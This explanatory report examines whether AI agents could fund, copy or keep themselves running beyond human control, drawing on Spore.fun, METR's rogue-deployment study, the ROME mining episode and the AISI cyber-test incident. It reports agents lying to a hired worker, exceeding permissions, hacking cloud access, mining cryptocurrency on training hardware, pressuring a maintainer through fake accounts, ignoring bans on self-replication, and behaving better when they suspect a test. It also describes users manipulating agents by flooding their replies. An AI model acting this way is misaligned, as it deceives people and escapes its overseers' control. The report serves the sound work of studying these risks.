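Spore.fun, which launched on 25 December 2024, was an attempt to run AI agents without a human operator. Its developers, led by Marvin Tong, described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent issued its own memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down.

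Hu and Rong studied the project using 17,214 posts by the original agent, financial records on the blockchain and interviews with two developers. The agents reproduced as designed. The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all thirteen descendants had stopped running and only the original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

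That balance would have covered the OpenLife agents' allowance of $15 a day for about 20 years. But Spore.fun's computing may have cost more, and any memecoins in the balance might have sold for much less than their listed value. Even so, the original agent is one of the better-documented examples of an agent with enough money to pay for its own computing.

The funds came from speculators. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that cryptocurrency enthusiasts treat money they put into an agent as "fun tokens" and don't much care if they lose it. Such supporters are generous while the fashion lasts but have no particular reason to stay when the price falls. The original agent had no other product to sell them.

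People also intervened more than the project's slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held an agent's coin voted on the characteristics of its children. Traders and their bots began buying up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left the young agent with little money, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. They also kept a switch that could end any agent.

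People could harm an agent as well as help it. The agents stored the replies they received on X and drew on them in later posts. Hostile users found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they repeated it often enough. In another attack, people flooded an agent's feed with messages about a coin until the agent treated the coin as its own. This weakness is hard to remove because an agent that depends on public support has to keep taking input from the public.

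Adam and Eve, whose lines both died out, started with identical code but made opposite statements about human help. When a developer proposed letting the community shape their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its children, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance, not to conscious intent.

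### Agents marketed as paying their own way

Several newer projects advertise agents that pay for their own computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, argues that a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, because it doesn't make the model any more intelligent and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off. The survey reports that companies building wallets and payment systems for agents often claim the opposite, on the grounds that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive by itself.

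There is little independent evidence of what the agents launched in 2026 earned or how long they lasted. Qu and colleagues wrote in April that most agents with their own wallets relied on one source of income, typically memecoins, which left them vulnerable to any change in a platform's rules. To judge a newer project's claims, an outsider would need to see its income, its bills and how long its agents had stayed online. A high coin price can't replace those records, because it mostly reflects what buyers hope will happen. The better-documented OpenLife trial isn't encouraging, because its agents ended up relying on an allowance from the researchers.

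### Why build an agent that nobody controls?

Hu and colleagues put this question to thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents, and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was trust. A founder who holds the keys to an investment fund's money can sell everything and disappear, a common fraud in cryptocurrency markets. The founder can't do this if only the agent has the keys. One interviewee said people trusted such agents because the keys "are held by agents, not humans".

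Others valued continuity. "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy," said the creator of a social app. Some distrusted large companies and wanted a system that no single company could edit. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent released on X with sole control of its own account and a cryptocurrency address. Its builders wanted to prove that no human was secretly controlling it.

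These builders want the agent to keep running for the benefit of its users, who can rely on it because its creator can't interfere. They don't need to care about the agent's welfare. But preventing interference gives them a reason to leave out the off switch. Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because users have to trust whoever controls a switch, but nobody can stop an agent that goes wrong without one.

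Machines are not always more trustworthy than people. Language models sometimes deceive people, despite one developer's claim that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", and they make mistakes that no fraudster would. Locking people out protects an agent from a dishonest founder, but not from its own errors or from false information that strangers post for it to read.

Profit is a less convincing motive for giving up control, since a developer whose agent makes money would presumably want to keep control of it. Qu and colleagues reply that the bigger threat to a developer's income often comes from platforms that suspend accounts or change their rules, so a more independent agent may earn more over time. This is a good reason to make an agent less dependent on any one platform, but a developer can do that by spreading it across several services while keeping the power to stop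 it. Qu and colleagues' stronger point is that some people will release agents simply as experiments, much as the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web released their inventions.

Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are, especially since the researchers recruited participants by contacting known developers and asking for referrals. The interviews also suggest that current agents are less independent than their developers want them to be. One manager pointed out that the models and the platforms where agents interact are still centralised. A game developer said that most agents today collapse if they lose their data feeds or access to outside services.

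### Workers who don't know their employer

The best-known example of a person helping an AI system without realising it comes from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In a test by METR, then called ARC Evals, an early version of the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

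The testers suggested using TaskRabbit, provided the account and carried out GPT-4's instructions in a web browser, which the model couldn't operate itself. So the test doesn't show that GPT-4 could have found and hired a worker alone, although it did come up with the lie itself. The test also included only one conversation, so we can't infer from it how often workers would believe such a story or refuse to help.

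RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people who know that their client may be software. Its homepage reads, "AI needs your body." According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can hire them for physical jobs such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending events.

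It is much harder to say how many agents have hired anyone. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers found only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers. Only 13% of users had connected a wallet, which they would need to be paid in cryptocurrency. The site later claimed over 500,000 registrations, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

The founder's profile on *RentAHuman*, a page on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, claims that RentAHuman reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If both figures are right, that is about four cents per user per month. This is the company's revenue, not the workers' pay, but it doesn't suggest that many users were doing regular paid work.

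heise online found that humans had written some of the requests on RentAHuman, and that others were nonsense, probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents. A writer who tried to earn money on the site met mostly bots asking people to promote AI start-ups, according to a summary by speckx in *RentAHuman Platform Review*. Companies were presumably using these bots to advertise.

Andon Labs' café and shop are better evidence that people will work for an AI manager, since their staff did real jobs for weeks or months. But a company paid the wages and was the legal employer. On RentAHuman, the employer is less obvious. Since the agent can't be a party to the contract, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) asks whether the contract is with the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the platform.

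Hired workers could do things for an agent that software can't, but paying them would add to the agent's money problem, and an agent with no income couldn't keep them for long. Volunteers could help without adding the expense of wages.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which many people had been using every day. Users protested at once, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

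Some of the protesters were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and described GPT-4o as "like a friend of my heart". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people had used GPT-4o as a companion and substitute therapist, and found its successors cold.

Users objected to losing GPT-4o for reasons besides attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). Other users had built GPT-4o into their work, and one called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". Paying customers in particular objected to losing the right to choose their tools. These users relied on GPT-4o as a product, and a sufficiently similar replacement might have satisfied them.

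The movement lasted and became more organised. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 11% were mainly about collective action to save the model, and another 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. The posts came only from people who had joined the discussion, so they don't show what the average ChatGPT user thought.

The first protest kept the model available to paying users for about six more months. The second failed, probably in part because the campaigners were a small minority by then. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people, but a company can disappoint so small a share of its customers without much harm to its business.

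The campaigners could only ask OpenAI to keep GPT-4o running, because it was a hosted model. If it had been an open-weight model, a few enthusiasts with enough money could have kept it running without the company's agreement. Public pressure on a developer therefore matters most for closed models.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. This can happen without the model wanting anything. OpenAI had made a product that some users liked enough to fight for. Their campaign is evidence about them, and it doesn't show that GPT-4o was trying to recruit them. A system that asked its users for help might get more of it, as Ayrey's experience suggests, but it might also alarm people who would otherwise have sympathised.

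### Can an agent rely on its helpers?

Helpers can lose interest, run out of money or change their minds. How much this matters depends on what each of them does. Suppose an agent has five helpers, and each has an independent 50% chance of leaving within a year. If any one helper is enough to keep the agent running, it has a 97% chance of still having the help it needs at the end of the year. If it needs all five, because one pays the bills, another holds the account and the others do equally necessary jobs, the chance is 3%.

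People who help an AI system often stop helping at the same time. A fall in the price of a memecoin affects everyone who holds it, and a scandal could drive away most of an agent's admirers in a week. A large following may therefore be less dependable than one committed person.

The person who helps an agent may also be its owner, in which case the agent may not have left its intended deployment. Ayrey wanted Truth Terminal to post on X, and Spore.fun's developers wanted their agents to fend for themselves. Both projects show that people will deliberately give agents money and independence, but neither is an example of agents escaping. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* likewise distinguishes self-sovereign agents from rogue ones.

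An agent can cross that line without changing its behaviour. If its owner launches it, gives up the power to stop it and later wants it to stop, the agent is then running against the owner's wishes. Spore.fun's switch and Ayrey's control of his bot kept those projects well short of this point.

Everyone in these cases was either helping a system its owner wanted to run or asking the owner to keep it. Supporting an agent that its owner or the authorities were trying to shut down would be riskier and might be illegal, so fewer people would do it. But an agent doesn't need many supporters, because one person paying for a server could keep a modest open-weight model running for years.

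## Could a system keep running on access it has already been given?

A company that deploys an AI agent pays for the model and the computing, and often lets the agent use an employee's credentials. If the agent started a process that nobody had asked for, the company would pay for that too until someone noticed. The agent wouldn't need to open a new account, earn money or break into anything. The process would still be a rogue deployment, because general permission to start computing jobs doesn't cover every job an agent might start.

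Many companies now let AI agents work with their employees' access. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that sending an agent off to work by chat message was "basically the standard of any modern engineering team". In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that most people who use agents at technology companies give the agents all their own permissions and let them act without asking for approval. At an AI company, those permissions usually include starting jobs on the company's cloud computers.

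An agent's access can also outlast the work it was granted for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from permanently removing its identity and permissions. A company that only ends the session may leave behind a registration that its other systems still trust. The paper recommends treating an agent as a non-human employee, with a formal departure procedure that someone can verify.

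### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, the first systematic study of whether agents inside AI companies could start rogue deployments. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their staff used the models.

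METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It assessed capability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. It judged what agents might attempt using incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

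METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

Wiblin describes a minimal rogue deployment as having roughly the compute that the agent's human user could obtain, which at Anthropic would be enough to run about one copy of a leading model. David Rein, who worked on the study from inside Anthropic, estimated that the company would catch a model doing anything substantial within a few days, or weeks at most. If a company had a one-in-five chance of noticing a rogue deployment each day, for example, the deployment would have about a 4% chance of lasting two weeks.

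The agents' uneven skills explain this. METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at predicting what an adversary would do. An agent can rerun a program that fails, but it may not get another chance after one bad mistake during an investigation.

An agent could take extra compute simply to finish a task. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and the tasks usually come with a limit on resources. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account the testers had supplied. The account had run out of credit, so the agent found a free model online and used that instead.

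METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power". Apparently, none of the four companies had given it a clear example of agents building up resources for their own purposes.

This finding depends on the companies' records, which can't include incidents nobody noticed. Still, it suggests that a rogue deployment would probably begin as a shortcut. An agent that takes compute to finish an assignment has no obvious reason to keep it afterwards, though it may fail to shut the process down.

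The findings also cover only the agents in use in February and March, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud by hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's explanation, Axios reports, was that the agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. The think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes in the company's systems, apparently for future versions of itself. Such notes can outlast the process that wrote them, but a later model would have to find and act on them.

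### The ROME case

The closest reported case of an agent taking its developer's compute for an unrelated purpose comes from researchers linked to Alibaba, a Chinese company that was not part of METR's study. They were building ROME, an open-source model designed to work as an agent, and they describe the episode in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about their training methods.

The firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, while the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in the logs that the agent had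 started the actions responsible.

The researchers concluded that the agent had diverted processors assigned to training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, which increased their costs. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

Using assigned processors for mining misuses existing access and doesn't require a break-in. Trying to reach internal systems is closer to hacking, so the episode is a mixed case.

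It is much less clear why the agent did this. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent sought money to complete its task, or that mining was an accidental by-product of a process that tries many actions. The researchers don't say which they mean, and their account quotes none of the agent's reasoning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* suggests that the training data may have included material about automated mining, and cautions against treating the behaviour as a conscious choice.

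Either ROME or one of the several other models that produced examples for its training could have done the mining. News reports, including The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), name ROME. But the researchers describe the episode in a chapter on preparing training data, while also attributing it to reinforcement learning, which came later in ROME's training.

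The account doesn't specify how much the agent mined, how long it went on or who would have received the coins. A wallet belonging to an employee or a stranger would suggest that a person was involved. The account also doesn't mention whether the team looked for instructions hidden in material the agent read. *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions from Axios.

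If the researchers' explanation is right, an agent can misuse the compute it has without being told to. That would still fall well short of an agent sustaining itself. The researchers don't report that the agent spent any coins, paid for its own computing or tried to keep a copy of itself running. Alibaba was paying for the processors, so even a large number of coins wouldn't have shown that the agent could cover its costs.

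The team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model and adding examples of safe behaviour to its training. The firewall caught the misbehaving model because the traffic broke ordinary security rules, not because the firewall was set up to detect such models.

### Agents that nobody is watching

An agent can also keep running because nobody turns it off. In the best-documented cases, agents ran for days with little supervision, but their owners were still around. There appears to be no well-documented case of an ordinary agent that kept doing useful work for months after its owner had abandoned it.

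*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine running around the clock, and some had full administrative rights on it. The agents still rarely took the initiative, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. In the first part of the trial, the tasks they scheduled for themselves often failed to run.

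The agents were much better at starting programs than at stopping them. When a researcher asked one to monitor a file, it set up two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was complete. The agent could explain why many such programs would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the existing ones running.

In another test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages and always ask a follow-up question. They kept going for at least nine days before their owner stepped in, and designed a system for coordinating their work during the exchange. They had used about 60,000 tokens by the time the researchers wrote up the test. A single run of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation typically produces at least a thousand times as many, so the cost of the conversation was unlikely to alert anyone.

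The researchers had set up this loop on purpose, after a false alarm. The owner had panicked at what looked like an endless conversation between agents and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Outsiders could easily make the same mistake about other agents that seem to run by themselves.

An agent called MJ Rathbun had less supervision and did more harm. Its anonymous operator set it up in early 2026 to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and let it manage its own schedule and blog. When a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a long attack on him. According to the maintainer's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator later came forward and said that most of their messages to the agent had been five to ten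 words long, with "min supervision".

The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. The maintainer then asked for it to be shut down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub became inactive. Nobody has confirmed who the operator was. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. In the most likely case, the agent stayed online because the operator, who could have stopped it, found the experiment interesting.

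Unattended agents also break down. *The Container That Forgot to Stop* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an agent on an office laptop whose subscription to a hosted model had expired. Its software kept running but could do no useful work without the model. Two days later, it was still trying to call the model every ten minutes and still rated its progress as "continuous". If it kept to that schedule, the provider had refused nearly 300 calls by then.

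An error can stop an agent just as an unpaid bill can. In pashpashpash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the owner of an agent that posted on social media called it "a self-sustaining machine powered by charity and humiliation". One morning, the owner found that it had done nothing for more than six hours because the model's provider was rejecting a badly formatted request. Starting a new session fixed the problem but erased the agent's memory of everything it had done.

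A company's agent would probably last longer than a hobbyist's in the same circumstances. Companies renew subscriptions automatically, and their engineers restart failed processes, sometimes without knowing what they are for. An agent whose user had changed jobs might therefore stay funded and maintained.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is a work of design fiction about a more lasting kind of abandonment. It is written as a technical standard from 2035 for passing on blockchain-based agents whose owners have died, lost their keys or lost interest. It argues that logging, oversight and liability all depend on a responsible person, so an agent that outlives its owner may no longer be subject to any of them. So far, though, a lapsed subscription has been enough to stop a real agent.

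### Staying inside or leaving

An agent that stays inside its employer's systems already has a model, compute, money and accounts, which are four of the five things it would need elsewhere. If it left, it would have to find them itself, and money may be the hardest to get. 80,000 Hours reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and it made none in any of its four runs.

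The gap is widest at a leading AI company, which has enormous amounts of compute and may be using models it hasn't released. An agent outside would have to pay for a public model or run an open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best public models. Taking the company's own model would be difficult. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to their model weights, though Wiblin knew of no such rule at several other developers.

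The disadvantage is that this access is less likely to last. The employer owns or rents the machines, keeps the logs and can withdraw the agent's permissions without asking anyone else. It also has more reason to investigate than an outside host that is paid on time, because it is paying for compute it doesn't get to use.

METR's conclusions apply to four companies that employ many AI specialists and have reason to worry about rogue agents. An ordinary business may watch its agents less closely, but it probably also has fewer suitable processors and no model of its own. Its agents then depend on a hosted model, which either the business or the provider can cut off.

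Staying could be dangerous even if it didn't last. Wiblin notes that a model might use its first few days to create weaknesses that made later sabotage easier, although the company could undo most of these once it discovered the deployment. But discovery depends on somebody deciding to investigate, and a small process that did no visible harm could run for as long as the company kept paying for the machine.

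## Do AI systems try to do this without being told to?

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, compute and time, and an agent can't finish anything once it is shut down. A capable agent might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, even if nobody had asked it to and it placed no value on its own existence. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) traces the prediction to work by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Joseph Carlsmith in 2022.

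The argument is about what would be useful to an agent, which depends on how much work the agent has left. Suppose that renting a second server takes two hours and then doubles the agent's speed. A 100-hour job would take 52 hours, but a one-hour job would take 2.5 hours. Renting the server saves time only on jobs longer than four hours. Once the job is finished, an agent with no other goal gains nothing by staying online.

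### Do present systems have long-term goals?

The main objection is that the argument assumes stable long-term goals, which present systems may lack. Most agents get their goal from an instruction, and each new session brings a new one. An agent told to book a flight does not need a server after the flight is booked. The same model may be fixing a program for another user, with no obvious purpose that connects the two jobs.

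The objection is weaker for long tasks. Users now give agents work that lasts for days, and agents can use notes to keep pursuing a goal from one session to the next. Some instructions also have no end point. An agent told to keep a website online has a reason to keep itself running for as long as the instruction stands, even if it has no goals of its own. Training might also give a model preferences that persist across tasks, but nobody has shown that it does.

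Experiments can test what agents do when they haven't been told to replicate or survive. But every experiment has to put the agent in some situation, and the result depends on how strongly that situation suggests trying to do either.

### Copying under pressure

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 model variants two jobs on a cluster of machines, with ten runs of each. Neither prompt mentioned replication. In one, the agent's service was getting more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. The other was the Shanghai experiment that Liu and colleagues also reported, in which the agent had to keep its service available while copies of it disappeared.

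Besides success rates, Zhang and colleagues counted how often agents launched more copies than the job required. They concluded that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Their tables show that 14 of the 21 variants launched extra copies in half or more of their runs on at least one of the two jobs.

The rates for six of the models suggest how much this depended on the job:

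| Model | Runs with surplus copies: overloaded service | Runs with surplus copies: disappearing service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Across all 21 variants, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.15, close to zero. If some models had a general drive to multiply, they would presumably have made surplus copies in both jobs.

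Engineers also commonly launch copies to deal with either problem. The prompt for the second job told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep its service continuously available, and the agent could complete that job only by setting up a new copy elsewhere. The surplus copies show that many agents worked wastefully, but they are weak evidence that the agents were trying to preserve themselves. Some failures looked more like confusion. Qwen3-8B, for example, once made copies of the first service in an alphabetical list instead of its own.

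Two variations on the overload job come closer to testing for self-preservation. Zhang and colleagues tried them on four models. One variation forbade the agent from using any of the cluster's resources. The other kept this ban and added that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

o4-mini launched copies in nine runs out of ten without the ban and in two with it. When the researchers added the threat to the ban, it did so in three. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can make it less likely to follow a rule, but the difference is a single run. The threat did not change how often the other three models launched copies. Under the ban, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did so and Qwen3-32B did so in nine runs out of ten, with or without the threat.

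The results under the ban were more worrying. According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped replicating when told to stop, but its table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 launched copies in every run. Two of the four models therefore mostly ignored the explicit ban, although it left them no obvious way to do the job.

### A simulated world where agents can die

Masumori (who later worked on OpenLife) and Ikegami gave most of their agents no task. They placed the agents on a 30-by-30 grid where energy sources appeared. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and it died when it ran out. The prompts described this world and the available actions, which included reproducing, sharing energy and attacking other agents to take theirs, but contained no instruction to survive.

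In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced when energy was plentiful, and their numbers grew exponentially. But they could only move, stay still or reproduce, so an agent that tried each available action would have reproduced too.

In the next test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. All the published percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so 83% would be five of the six.

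The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the path went through lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Hesitation in this experiment may not show self-preservation, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to avoid dying before it could collect it. The models that always entered the poison made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. The experiment appears to set survival against an assigned task, which would make it a better test of self-preservation than the copying experiments, but the two goals may not have been in conflict.

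Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival-oriented habits from the text they are trained on. Alternatively, the models may be continuing a survival story, because a prompt about energy, death and attack resembles the opening of one. The prompt's wording affected the results. When the researchers described the situation as a "game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

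If behaviour depends this much on wording, an agent's instructions may affect its apparent wish to survive more than the choice of model does. OpenLife's agents became more active after researchers removed an instruction against self-preservation and described them as artificial life. A developer who tells an agent that it will die when its money runs out may get an agent that tries to stay alive.

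### What has happened since December 2025

AISI reported in December 2025, after testing more than 30 AI systems over two years, that there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. It said the same of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

There still appears to be no well-documented public case of an agent copying itself or gathering resources in order to survive. The reason for the cryptocurrency mining in the ROME case is unclear, and METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power at the four companies it studied. But agents have since taken some of the steps such an attempt might involve, on the live internet and without being told to.

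The most striking example is the July 2026 incident during AISI's cyber tests, where agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

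In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded in its first report that Mythos 5 did this to complete its assigned task, not to keep itself running. The published accounts don't describe any attempt by the model to copy its weights, earn money or stay online after the test. The incident is evidence that an agent may deceive strangers and open accounts under false identities when this seems useful for its work. An agent assigned to keep itself running might find the same methods useful.

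One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these. Resources from one run therefore remained in use after it ended, although each agent was only trying to solve the challenge.

The conditions of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the incident, because agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

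### Did the model think it was harming real people?

During the incident, Mythos 5 stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model behaved as it did. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested whether better information would have stopped the model.

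The agent relied on a summary of earlier work to continue its task. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the agent continue with simulated tools so that it couldn't affect anyone. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 such additions. When the researchers asked it directly, however, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

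Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's faulty arguments always supported the conclusion that it could continue. For example, it often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, even though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, but they concede that this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis and also identifies a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

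The difference between the model's answers and its conduct also limits what interviews can reveal. A model that says it would never copy itself without permission may be describing the rules accurately and still break them halfway through a difficult task.

To see whether other models behave similarly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models in them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the assigned task in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did it.

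Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 may have scored zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5's reasoning for holding back was mainly that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mainly concerned practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when they stopped short. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might get past those obstacles, so its zero is weaker evidence of a low propensity.

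Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity. But the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that started an unauthorised process entirely within Anthropic's own systems.

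### Why low figures are hard to read

Anthropic's newest models appear to be much better at staying within their limits. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes, the closed-off environments where developers test models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

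This test is relevant because a stray credential could give an agent compute or an account that nobody meant it to have. The results also matter beyond the small group of organisations with access to Mythos 5.2, because Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

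Part of the improvement may come from models recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

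Suspicion of being tested could account for most of the apparent improvement. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and always behaves well in those. If it breaks the rules in 3.1% of all scenarios, it must break them in 31% of the scenarios where it doesn't suspect a test, which is close to Mythos 5's overall rate of 39%. But the overall rate could also be 3.1% if suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour, and then the improvement would be real.

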